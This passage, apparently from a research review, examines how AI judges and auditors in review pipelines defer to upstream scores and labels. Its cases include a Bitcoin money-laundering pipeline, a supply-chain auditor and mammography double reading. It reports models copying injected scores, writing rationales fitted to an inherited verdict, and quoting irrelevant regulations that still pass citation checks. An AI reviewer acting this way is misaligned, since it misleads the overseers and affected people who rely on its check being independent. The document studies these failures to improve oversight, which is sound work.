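Here *X* is the text being judged and *C* is the label. A judge can meet the condition for verdicts but fail this one by reaching the same verdict under both labels while changing its reasons to suit each.

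Tapwal and colleagues had five small open-weight models compare pairs of summaries, usually two paraphrases by the same language model, so that neither deserved to win. They used five versions of each comparison:

- *Blind* had no labels.
- *Truth* had labels that the experiment treated as correct.
- *Flip* swapped those labels.
- *Placebo* had official-looking badges that conveyed nothing about quality.
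- *Reveal-After* showed the swapped labels, recorded a verdict, then gave the correct labels and asked again.

With an ordinary prompt, swapped labels barely moved the judges towards the summary the labels favoured. Under the "correct" labels, all the movement was towards the favoured summary, but that doesn't show how large the movement was. The results are therefore weak evidence that these judges copied labels.

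The measurements of explanations are also hard to interpret. When swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged, 43 percent of one model's explanations were closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other. An explanation unaffected by the labels could be closer to either description, and the paper gives no figure for the Blind version as a comparison and no confidence intervals.

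The proposed remedy, *Proof-Before-Preference*, makes the judge write down its evidence before it can favour either summary. The judge first takes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passage behind each note and giving no verdict. It cannot change these notes later. It then scores each summary using only the notes, and finally adds up the scores to rank the summaries.

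In the Reveal-After test, judges with an ordinary prompt changed their verdicts 76 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 22 percent under Proof-Before-Preference. Verdicts were more stable under Proof-Before-Preference partly because judges called 82 to 94 percent of the Blind comparisons ties, while judges with the ordinary prompt called almost none ties. A tie was usually correct for these pairs, but the result is weaker evidence for cases with a right and a wrong answer.

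Organising the reasons did not by itself stop the judges from favouring a padded summary. When the researchers added redundant text to one summary, verdicts shifted towards it by 4 to 11 points under the ordinary prompt, by at most 2 under Proof-Before-Preference, and by 9 to 14 under a prompt that listed the four criteria but did not fix the notes in advance. Listing the criteria may have given the judges more ways to describe extra length as a merit.

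Proof-Before-Preference has a weakness as a defence against upstream verdicts, because its published prompt shows the judge the labels while it takes notes. Fixing the notes stops the judge from later rewriting them to suit its verdict, but it can still choose and word them to suit the label as it writes them.

### Checking the claims one by one

A justification written to fit an inherited verdict can still be useful if somebody checks it. A mathematical proof is equally valid whether its author found it through open inquiry or set out to defend a guess. Similarly, a reader can check whether a quoted legal clause applies or whether a diaphragm is flat without knowing why the reviewer mentioned it. Liu and Gao relied on this principle when they used a separate call to test notes against code.

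A good rationale is weak evidence for a verdict if wrong verdicts often come with equally good ones. Suppose a flagged case has a 27 percent chance of being bad, and the reviewer always upholds the flag. If the reviewer can write a fluent rationale for every case, fluency leaves the probability at 27 percent. Suppose a checker then examines each claim, and 95 percent of rationales for correct flags pass, compared with 60 percent of those for false flags. Passing raises the probability only to 37 percent. If just 10 percent of rationales for false flags pass, it rises to 78 percent. All of this information comes from the checker, because the reviewer never disagrees with a flag.

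Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, break a judge's rationale into single claims and score it in three ways. *Soundness* measures whether the evidence supports each claim and whether each inference follows. *Coverage* measures whether the rationale deals with the important issues, which another model lists without seeing the rationale or the verdict. *Decision support* measures whether the verified claims are enough for the verdict. The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together:

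$$Q = (S_{\text{sound}} \times S_{\text{coverage}} \times S_{\text{support}})^{1/3}$$

A rationale that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43 overall, while an ordinary average would give it 0.63, so excellent prose on minor points can't make up for a missing reason.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether rationales respond to evidence. They edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point. In 34 percent of cases, a Llama judge repeated a claim that the edit had made false. After training on rationales ranked by the three scores, it did so in 11 percent. Sun and colleagues caution that this does not prove that the rationales reflect how the judge decides. The scores also depend on other language models, which can make mistakes.

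Checking works best on specific claims. A checker could test Opus 5's statement about the diaphragm against the X-ray, or against the description Opus 5 wrote before it received the false finding, if the pipeline had kept that description. A statement that a transaction is "broadly consistent with" crime gives a checker little to test. True claims can still mislead. Both explanations of the three wallets would pass a check for accuracy, so the checker also needs a list of relevant facts compiled without knowledge of the label, including whether the wallets belong to an exchange.

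## Which component made the decision

The part of a pipeline that explains a flag may not be the part that caused it. A reviewer can write a sound rationale and still have no effect on the outcome, because another part would have produced the same result. In the Bitcoin pipeline, three parts can raise or cancel a flag: the judge, the *gate* (a second language-model call that checks the judge's flags against the cited regulations) and the wallet rule, which acts on wallet scores of 0.90 or more.

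Chaughule and colleagues developed a method for telling the two apart. They save every component's output, replace one or more of those outputs, and recompute the pipeline's decision. To remove a component, they replace its output with a neutral one: a judge abstains, a gate lets every flag through, and a rule never fires.

### Causes of a single decision

A component is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. Suppose the judge flags a transaction, the gate lets the flag through, and no linked wallet scores high enough to trigger the rule. Without the judge there would be no flag, so the judge is a but-for cause.

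Now suppose that a linked wallet scores 0.95. Removing the judge leaves the rule's flag in place, and removing the rule leaves the judge's, so neither is a but-for cause, although each was enough to produce the flag. To deal with such cases, Chaughule and colleagues use a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which also counts a part as a cause if it would have made the difference after some change to the others. Its *degree of responsibility* is

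$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other parts that would have to change first. Switching off the rule is enough to make the judge decisive, and the reverse is also true, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. In an 11–0 vote, five people would have to switch sides before any one of the remaining votes decided the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

### Shapley credit

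A single run can mislead, because a language model may answer differently the next time and one part can undo the work of another. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, averages a part's contribution over every combination of the other parts:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

Here *n* is the number of parts, *S* is any group of parts that doesn't include part *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the probability of a flag when only the parts in *S* are running. You can get the same number by adding the parts one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the probability changes when you add part *i*.

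Suppose the judge flags a harmless transaction, the gate rejects the flag, and the wallet rule plays no role. If the judge joins first, it raises the probability of a flag from 0 to 1, and the gate then lowers it to 0. If the gate joins first, neither changes the probability. Averaged over the two orders, the judge's credit is +1/2 and the gate's is −1/2. The credits sum to zero because the pipeline raises no flag, but their separate values show that the judge raised a false alarm and the gate corrected it.

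Responsibility and Shapley credit can differ. Chaughule and colleagues tried a version of the wallet rule that could also clear a flag if every linked wallet scored below 0.50. In eight combinations of case and model, the gate had already rejected every flag, so the rule had nothing to clear and its responsibility was zero. Its Shapley credit was −1/6 because in one of the six possible orders, judge then rule then gate, the rule joins before the gate and clears the flags itself. An auditor investigating what happened to one customer needs the responsibility figure, while an engineer deciding whether to keep the rule can learn more from the Shapley credit.

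With three or four parts, a computer can try every combination, but each extra part doubles the number of combinations. *AUDITA* (2026), an audit method for groups of AI agents, notes that finding actual causes is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large system.

### Direct and indirect effects of a score

A label-flip test measures how an upstream score changes the reviewer's verdict, but a score can also bypass the reviewer if a rule reads it. Let *J*(*s*) be the judge's verdict after seeing score *s*, and *Y*(*r*, *J*(*s*)) the final outcome when the rules read score *r*. When a score rises from *s* to *s′*, the *direct effect* changes only what the rules read, and the *indirect effect* changes only what the judge sees:

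$$\text{direct} = E\big[Y(s', J(s))\big] - E\big[Y(s, J(s))\big]$$

$$\text{indirect} = E\big[Y(s, J(s'))\big] - E\big[Y(s, J(s))\big]$$

Suppose a pipeline flags 10 of 100 cases when both the rules and the judge receive a low score. It flags 40 if only the rules receive a high score, a direct effect of 30 points, and 15 if only the judge does, an indirect effect of 5 points. If both receive a high score, it flags 42. The total effect is 32 points instead of 35 because three cases count toward both the direct and indirect effects.

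### The wallet rule's share of the flags

Chaughule and colleagues applied these measures to 120 transactions. Forty were "hard cases" linked to a wallet labelled illicit, and 80 were licit transactions for comparison. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, with a context window large enough for the full prompt. The table shows how much Shapley credit each part received for flags.

| Transactions | Wallet rule | Judge | Gate |
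|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 licit comparisons | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 hard cases | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The pipeline's average probability of flagging a transaction was 0.587, and the wallet rule accounts for about 94 percent of that. The judge flagged only licit transactions, and the gate cancelled most of these false alarms.

Identifying which component raised a flag doesn't show that the flag was correct. The dataset labels a wallet illicit if it took part in even one illicit transaction, so the hard cases can include honest transactions. Only eight of the 40 hard cases were themselves illicit. The rule flagged four of those eight, and the judge found "no clear violation" in all eight.

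The pipeline did little better on 74 other transactions, all of which the detector had scored below 0.5. It flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions and 18 of 48 licit ones, and every flag came from the wallet rule. A flag therefore multiplied the odds that a transaction was illicit by only 1.2, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.1, so it may not have raised the odds at all. For a simple statistical model that combined ten features of the transaction network, the figure was 3.2. That model was trained on only 56 illicit examples, so the result is preliminary, but it suggests that the network contained evidence the pipeline wasn't using.

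The setup can change which component seems responsible. When Chaughule and colleagues cut the prompts to 4,000 tokens, the judge's credit was indistinguishable from zero and the gate's turned positive. In the first runs, which also had truncated prompts, the judge never flagged a hard case, so the calculation necessarily gave the wallet rule all the credit for those cases. The researchers don't count that as a finding about the judge.

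### The judge's response to an injected score

To see what the judge relied on, Chaughule and colleagues switched off the gate and the wallet rule and showed the judge identical evidence with a score of either 0.10 or 0.90. Of the 76 sets of evidence, 24 came from an invented policy with known answers. Another 28 described money-laundering patterns in plain words. These came in matched pairs that differed only in the facts that made one a violation. The last 24 were real Bitcoin transactions with anonymous features.

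The pipeline's own prompt instructed the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier derived from the score, while a neutral prompt described the score as an uncertain estimate. Each cell shows the label effect in percentage points, first under the pipeline's prompt and then under the neutral prompt.

| Judge | Invented policy | Laundering patterns | Real Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (deployed) | 100 / 43 | 96 / 48 | 100 / 57 |
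| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 / 12 | 15 / 5 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81 / 15 | 86 / 9 | 100 / 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 / 0 | 42 / 10 | 100 / 0 |

The deployed judge followed the score almost everywhere. The larger models often went against it when they could read the facts, but on the anonymous features all four followed it every time under the pipeline's prompt. The model in the last cell never flagged anything, so its zero is not evidence that it judged independently of the score.

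A 100-point effect on the Bitcoin transactions is not in itself an error, because the features are unreadable and the detector is reasonably good, scoring a random illicit transaction above a random licit one about 87 percent of the time. The laundering patterns are a fairer test. When the score contradicted the facts, the deployed judge still followed it in 96 percent of calls, compared with 42 percent for Qwen2.5 14B and 16 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers wrote these cases themselves, and several violations are worded much like the regulation they break, so real cases would be harder to read. But all four models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at resisting a wrong score.

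The regulations had little influence on most judges. The researchers hid the score and swapped each case's clauses for clauses about a different laundering pattern. The deployed judge still flagged 90 percent of the violations, down from 100 percent with the right clauses. Only Qwen2.5 14B with the neutral prompt clearly responded to the swap, dropping from 99 to 41 percent. The judges often quoted an irrelevant clause word for word as the basis for a flag. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 103 of 138 flags, and every such quotation passed the pipeline's citation check, which only confirms that the words appear in the source. These cases were violations, so the verdicts were correct, but the cited clauses couldn't have justified them.

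### From the judge's verdict to the outcome

In the full pipeline, the deployed judge flagged nothing when shown a score of 0.1 or 0.3 and everything when shown 0.7 or 0.9. But raising the score from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the final flag rate by only 3.7 points, because the gate let through 32 of the judge's 600 flags and the wallet rule decided the rest. With Qwen2.5 14B as the judge, the final rate did not change. A label-flip test on the judge alone would have shown that it deferred completely to the score, but not that the score hardly affected the outcome. The final flags still depended on a different upstream model, the one that scored the wallets.

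The transaction score mattered more for suspicious activity reports, which are formal reports of possible money laundering. The pipeline escalates a case to a report only if the judge or the wallet rule has flagged it and the transaction score is at least 0.70. Raising the score used by the rules, while still giving the judge the low one, made a report 32 percentage points more likely with Llama and 55 points more likely with Qwen. The indirect effect, through the judge, was zero by design because the rules block a report when their score is below 0.70, regardless of the judge's verdict.

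### Evidence that still contained the score

Hiding the score from the judge did not make its verdicts independent. Without the score, Llama flagged all 120 transactions, while Qwen flagged 72 percent of the licit transactions with high scores and 37 percent of those with low scores.

The difference probably came from the evidence, because the agent that gathered it had seen the scores and investigated high-scoring transactions differently. Chaughule and colleagues removed the content of the evidence and kept only 14 features of its shape, such as the number of wallet lookups, the number of tool errors and whether the agent had run out of steps. A program given only these features for one high-scoring and one low-scoring transaction could tell which was which about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

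The search for regulations also depended on the score. On the laundering patterns, its queries found 14 percent of the clauses specific to each case, while queries written from the facts found 52 percent. It also returned the same clauses for a violation and its innocent counterpart. A pipeline that hides a score from its reviewer must therefore also hide it from any component that prepares the reviewer's evidence.

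### Two published pipelines

Chaughule and colleagues also ran smaller tests on two systems by other researchers. OCR-APT looks for cyberattacks in records of computer activity. A neural network selects suspicious groups of events, and a language model writes an attack report on each. The team gave the language model 26 groups, 8 malicious and 18 harmless, including some that the network would not have selected. The language model described all 26 as attacks, and did so again when the prompt no longer mentioned an alert and asked for a verdict of malicious or benign. The network's selection alone therefore determined which groups were reported as attacks.

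In RiskTagger, the language model's grade barely affects the final label. The published code turns every level of suspicion into the same label, "illicit", and drops an address without a label if the model finds nothing suspicious. Only a fixed rule can label an address licit. When the researchers added high-risk tags to the prompt, the final label changed for at most one of the 20 addresses linked to a known hack and at most one of the 20 presumed harmless.

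Both tests were small and used a Llama 8B model instead of the models the systems' developers chose. A stronger model might well distinguish attacks from harmless events in OCR-APT. It would make less difference in RiskTagger, where the code discards the distinctions between grades.

### When a score is legally a decision

Whether a score decided an outcome also matters under European data protection law, because people have extra rights when it did. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

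The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen*, a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A woman known as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

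The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Treating the score as only preparation would also have left a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have owed OQ a detailed explanation because it would not have made a decision, and the bank couldn't have given one because banks generally don't know how a bureau calculates its scores.

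As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behaved. That finding is more like an average effect across many applicants than a but-for test of whether the score caused one refusal. Agreement between the score and the banks' refusals would be weaker evidence on its own, since a bank that studied missed payments for itself might turn down the same low-scoring applicants.

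Some later courts have required proof about the individual case. In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), reviewed a case about a mail-order company that had looked up a customer's credit score. A lower court had found that a poor score *could* lead to an automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments. The higher court overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that the company made a specific decision about this customer, let alone that the score was decisive. In Germany, OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) likewise holds that a mere possibility of influence is not enough. By contrast, in LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the court presumes that a score was decisive if a company paid for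 it, unless someone proves otherwise.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed the burden of proof on October 21, 2026. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the court named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. When a score was decisive, the credit bureau must disclose how it rated and weighted each type of data, and it cannot refuse on the grounds of trade secrecy alone. SCHUFA still won the four appeals, and a court in Dresden must now examine each score separately.

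Germany also has a new provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on November 20, 2026. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a position paper by the country's data protection authorities, explains that the provision creates another exception to the ban in Article 22. A score can therefore count as a decision and still be lawful, but the company needs a separate legal basis for processing the data.

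### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, nobody may act on a match until two people have each confirmed it separately, with exceptions for some police and border work.

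These duties do not apply yet. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) describes the amending regulation the EU published in July 2026. Article 14 now applies from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Awareness is a modest safeguard: in Skitka's experiments, reminders to verify did not help, and teaching students about automation bias helped only in part.

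### An AI reviewer between the score and the outcome

A refusal based on a credit score would still be an automated decision if a language model reviewed the case first. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines an automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and a second model adds none, however carefully it reads the file. For the same reason, an AI reviewer can't serve as the human overseer that Article 14 requires.

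Whether an AI reviewer copies an upstream score could change which company has to explain the decision. If a bank's reviewer copies a credit bureau's score, the score plays the determining role, and under the SCHUFA ruling the bureau has made a decision. If the reviewer often overturns the score after reading the applicant's file, the bureau can argue that its score was only one input and that the bank's system decided. The bank couldn't settle this by pointing to the reviewer's written reasons, since they may look the same in both cases. The ruling dealt with banks that relied on a score, not with a chain of models, so courts may treat such chains differently.

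An AI reviewer could also make the score's influence easier to prove. A loan officer can't forget the score and decide again, but a bank can resubmit the same file to its AI reviewer with a different score. A result for the applicant's own file would come closer to what the Austrian court required than an average over thousands of others. The bank would need to have kept the full prompt and the exact version of the model, and the applicant would need a way to make the bank run the test.

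SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a 2025 ruling in which the EU court said that companies must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. A reviewer's rationale that discusses income and missed payments would not meet that standard if the reviewer had followed the upstream model's score instead.

A human supervisor could be misled in the same way. In the Bitcoin pipeline, an analyst who receives a flag with quoted regulations might check the quotations and find them accurate. Asking why a linked wallet scored above 0.90 would be more useful, but nothing in the quotations would prompt the analyst to do so.

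## Hiding the upstream verdict from the reviewer

A reviewer can't copy a verdict it hasn't seen. In *blind review*, the pipeline withholds the upstream verdict until the reviewer has committed to its own. The strictest version never reveals it to the reviewer, and a fixed rule or a person combines the two verdicts. In *commit-first* review, the reviewer records its verdict, then sees the upstream one and may revise its own. A pipeline can also pass on the upstream model's observations without its conclusions, such as "three transfers within an hour" without "high risk".

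*When Does a Second Model Help?* adds "information restriction", in which the reviewer receives finished work without the instructions behind it. This may work for finding bugs, but a reviewer checking a post against a policy has to see the policy.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried telling the reviewer to disregard the verdict, which would be simpler than hiding it. The warning helped with message labels but did not reduce the influence of a prior score.

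### Blind verification in forensic laboratories

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them, and a second examiner then checks the result. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center runs these checks. The second examiner can normally see the first one's notes and conclusions, but the laboratory hides them in selected cases. A manager documents both conclusions before the two examiners discuss the case.

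Only one study has measured the effect of verification by a second examiner in firearms work, according to *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*. The odds that the second examiner disagreed with the first were five times as high when the second didn't know the first's conclusion. For example, if informed examiners disagreed in 2 percent of cases, blind examiners would disagree in about 9 percent. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status. The study shows that the first conclusion influenced the second, but it doesn't show whether blind examiners were more accurate, because it used real cases in which the true answers were unknown.

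*Biased and Biasing* reports that in April 2024 an Oregon court barred prosecutors from presenting evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first examiner's conclusions, because the second examiner had known those conclusions beforehand.

*Linear sequential unmasking* controls the order in which an examiner sees the evidence. A fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner can then make only limited changes to those notes and must document them, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains. The FBI laboratory moved towards this approach partly because of the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case. An expanded version, described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, starts with the information that is most objective, most relevant and least biasing.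 By the same logic, a model reviewing a security alert would read the logs first, then another model's summary of them, and then the alert's severity rating.

### Two readers for each mammogram

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres, where two readers examine every mammogram. For about a third of the women, the second reader was blind to the first reader's decision. Among women at their first screening, if the first reader wanted to recall the patient for more tests, the second agreed 74.7 percent of the time when informed and 69.8 percent when blind. If the first reader saw no reason for a recall, the second asked for one about 2.3 percent of the time in both conditions. The second readers seem to have been influenced by decisions to recall but not by decisions against it, whereas most of the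 language models that Liu and Gao tested were more easily misled by assurances.

English centres send disagreements to a third reader or a group, so a second reader who copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman bypasses that check. Where second readers couldn't see the first reader's verdict, 22.1 percent of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6 percent where they could. The share of all women found to have cancer was about the same. Other differences between centres may explain part of the gap, since first readers also recalled slightly fewer women where the second reader was blind, and they had no earlier verdict to copy.

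Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch study in a programme that recalled every woman the readers disagreed about. Blind double reading found 83 percent of cancers, compared with 76 percent for informed double reading, but it also led to more false alarms. The effect of blinding evidently depends on what happens after a disagreement.

The extra recalls can include many false positives. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on a series of 99,013 mammograms in which the first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. Blind second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. About 13 percent of the extra recalls found a cancer, compared with 21 percent of the first readers' recalls.

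In Scottish breast cancer screening, second readers start blind but can choose to look at the first reader's opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. Pairs that agreed more did not find significantly fewer cancers, but the study had only 11 readers and could not establish which of them had looked at the first opinion. An AI agent that can open the upstream verdict with a tool is in the same position, so a pipeline should block access until the agent has answered.

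### Committing to an answer first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether people rely less on AI advice if they have to decide before seeing it. 199 people were shown photographs of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its advice immediately, while others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

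When the AI was wrong, 8 percent of answers identified the right ingredient if the advice appeared immediately, and 27 percent did under the other three designs. People with no AI got 49 percent right on the same questions. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short delay. They also didn't improve overall accuracy. However, a pipeline can keep the reviewer's first answer, so it needn't lose a correct verdict that the reviewer later abandons.

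A language model reviewer has to commit to its own answer before the other model's answer enters its prompt. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026), open-weight models reviewed each other's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning. One task was to count the numbers below 1,000 with exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so there are 11. A Llama model listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. A Qwen model answered 11 on its own, but when it reviewed Llama's work, it wrote down the correct limit of 31, copied the list that stopped at 29 and answered 10.

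Zhang and Shrestha then told some reviewers to commit to their own answer first, in the same call and with the other model's answer already visible. On questions that the reviewer answered correctly when working alone and the other model got wrong, the final answer was right 55 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent under the ordinary instructions. In mathematics, the reviewers often skipped the commitment.

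A separate call works much better, but only if the reviewer can do the task. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) cites measurements by Zhou in which a judge accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers when it reasoned step by step with the answer in view, and 1.2 percent when it had to commit to its own answer first and accept only a match. Gozel examined 24 standard judge configurations in widely used software and found that nine used the first method and none used the second.

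Gozel's own experiment used a loop in which one model wrote 96 solutions to a coding task and a score guided the search towards better ones. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel ran each task twice and counted the solutions that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests.

| Task | High-scoring wrong solutions, ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
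|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 |

On the second task, the judge's own solution wrongly accepted malformed durations, so commit-first judging rewarded solutions with the same fault. Gozel recommends first checking whether the judge can solve a sample of the tasks. That check is rough, because Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in only one of three separate attempts, and its success under commit-first judging may have been partly luck.

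Passing on observations alone can also lose information. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had a judge extract evidence from two answers in one call, then choose between them in another using only that evidence. Over 24,000 judgments by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, this reduced agreement with human preferences by 4 to 6 percentage points compared with doing both steps in a single call. The extracted evidence is useful for an audit, but the reviewer still needs the original material.

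### Deleting one clause from a report

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, measured what happens when a reviewer sees the upstream observations but not the conclusion. Six AI agents handled successive steps of a simulated supply chain: raw-material certification, manufacture, inspection, freight, distributor intake, and shop intake. Arslan introduced a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. Each agent filed a report without seeing the others', and an auditor, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, had to name the step where the defect entered.

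Before collecting the data, Arslan had registered a different hypothesis, that telling agents they shared responsibility, instead of holding each one individually responsible, would affect how often they reported problems, and that this effect would grow as more companies divided up the chain. The effect did not grow detectably with either of the two models that played the agents. The experiment with the clause was exploratory, so it deserves more caution than a planned test, although Arslan later repeated it under protocols fixed in advance.

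Each agent that reported a problem gave the type of anomaly, a description and the clause "Suspected origin: step N". Arslan deleted only that clause and ran the auditor again on the same reports. In the table, the agents count as right if at least one named the true step, and wrong otherwise.

| Model playing the agents | Agents' suspicion | Auditor correct with the clause | Without the clause | Change in points |
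|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

(Arslan calculated the changes from unrounded figures.) When the agents were wrong and the clause was present, the auditor did much worse than the 20 percent expected from guessing among the five steps. The GPT agents blamed the first step in 95 percent of their reports about missing records, and the auditor usually repeated one of their suspicions. The clause doesn't account for the whole problem, since the same auditor found the true step in 60.3 percent of the GPT agents' wrong cases when it read the raw documents instead of the reports. To rule out a change in the auditor between runs, Arslan also reran both versions together in random order and got nearly the same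 results.

In another test, the prompt told the auditor that there might be no defect. The auditor made no allegation in any of 7,996 defect-free episodes in which no agent had raised an alarm. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4 percent of episodes with GPT agents and 62.6 percent with Claude agents. Arslan concludes that the auditor relays allegations more than it checks them. The false-alarm episodes support this better than the episodes without alarms, where making no allegation was the correct response.

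More capable auditors deferred too. When the agents were wrong, deleting the clause raised the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 by 8.5 to 39.0 points. When the agents were right, deleting it lowered these auditors' accuracy by 30.0 and 17.5 points on the GPT agents' reports. On the Claude agents' reports, the drops were 4.5 and 1.5 points, which could be chance.

Arslan then repeated the experiment with a software delivery process in which six vendors handled steps such as building, testing and security scanning. Deleting the clause raised the original auditor's accuracy by 47.7 and 61.1 points where the agents were wrong. It made no detectable difference where the agents were right, which Arslan attributes to these records containing enough evidence for the auditor to find the right step without help.

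### When withholding improves accuracy

Whether to delete the clause depends on how often the agents are wrong. If *q* is the probability that the upstream verdict is wrong, *G* is the gain in accuracy from hiding a wrong verdict and *C* is the loss from hiding a correct one, the net effect is

$$\Delta = qG - (1 - q)C$$

Hiding the verdict breaks even when the two terms are equal. With the GPT agents' figures, this happens at

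$$q = \frac{C}{G + C} = \frac{14.7}{41.2 + 14.7} \approx 0.26$$

The auditor therefore does better without the clause if the agents are wrong more than about 26 percent of the time. The GPT agents were wrong in 59.5 percent of these episodes, so removing the clause gives a net gain of about 19 points. Arslan's overall accuracy for the GPT agents rises less, from 26.0 to 35.5 percent, but 35.5 percent is below both of the matching rates in the table, so it evidently covers other episodes as well. For the Claude agents, the break-even point is 25 percent and the error rate was 27 percent, so the clause should make almost no difference on average. Overall accuracy indeed barely changed, from 63.2 to 63.5 percent.

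The 26 percent threshold is specific to this case. The threshold was above 30 percent for both of the more capable auditors on the GPT agents' reports, and close to zero in the software experiment, where hiding a correct suspicion did almost no harm. A team has to measure *G* and *C* for its own reviewer by running labelled cases with and without the verdict.

The calculation also has to use the error rate of the verdicts the reviewer will see. In the queue with 2 percent bad cases, the upstream model is wrong about only 5 percent of all cases, but 73 percent of its flags are false. With Arslan's figures for *G* and *C*, the pipeline should hide those flags. Only 0.2 percent of the unflagged cases are bad, so the same calculation would support showing the reviewer the all-clear, even if the reviewer's job were to find missed cases. The formula counts every error equally, so a team that cares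 more about misses has to weight the gains and losses by the harm each error causes.

The loss *C* also assumes that nobody uses the hidden verdict later. Arslan suggests storing conclusions in a separate field, which the pipeline can withhold from the auditor but still supply to other components.

### What withholding can't hide

Deleting a field doesn't remove a conclusion that also appears in the text. When the Claude agents were right, their written descriptions named the true step or the responsible company in about 60 percent of episodes. Deleting the clause led to a drop of 9.0 points across all these episodes, but 25.2 points in those without such a mention. The reports still began with the word "ESCALATED", which revealed to the auditor that an agent had raised an alarm even when the agent's attribution of blame was hidden.

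The instructions can also give away the verdict. A US database links bullets and cartridge cases from different crimes and sends the leads to examiners. According to *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, each lead comes with a statement that it "must be confirmed by a trained firearms examiner". A prompt that asks a model to "confirm this alert" has the same fault, and a neutral question about whether the activity is malicious would avoid it. Even with neutral wording, a case's presence in a queue of flagged cases implies a verdict, and evidence gathered by an agent that saw the score may still reflect that score.

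Blinding doesn't prevent two reviewers from making the same mistake independently. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that a second examiner working independently would repeat 19 percent of the first examiner's missed matches. Many of the misses came from a few error-prone examiners, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to do better. Two language models trained on similar text may repeat each other's mistakes more often.

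### Settling disagreements

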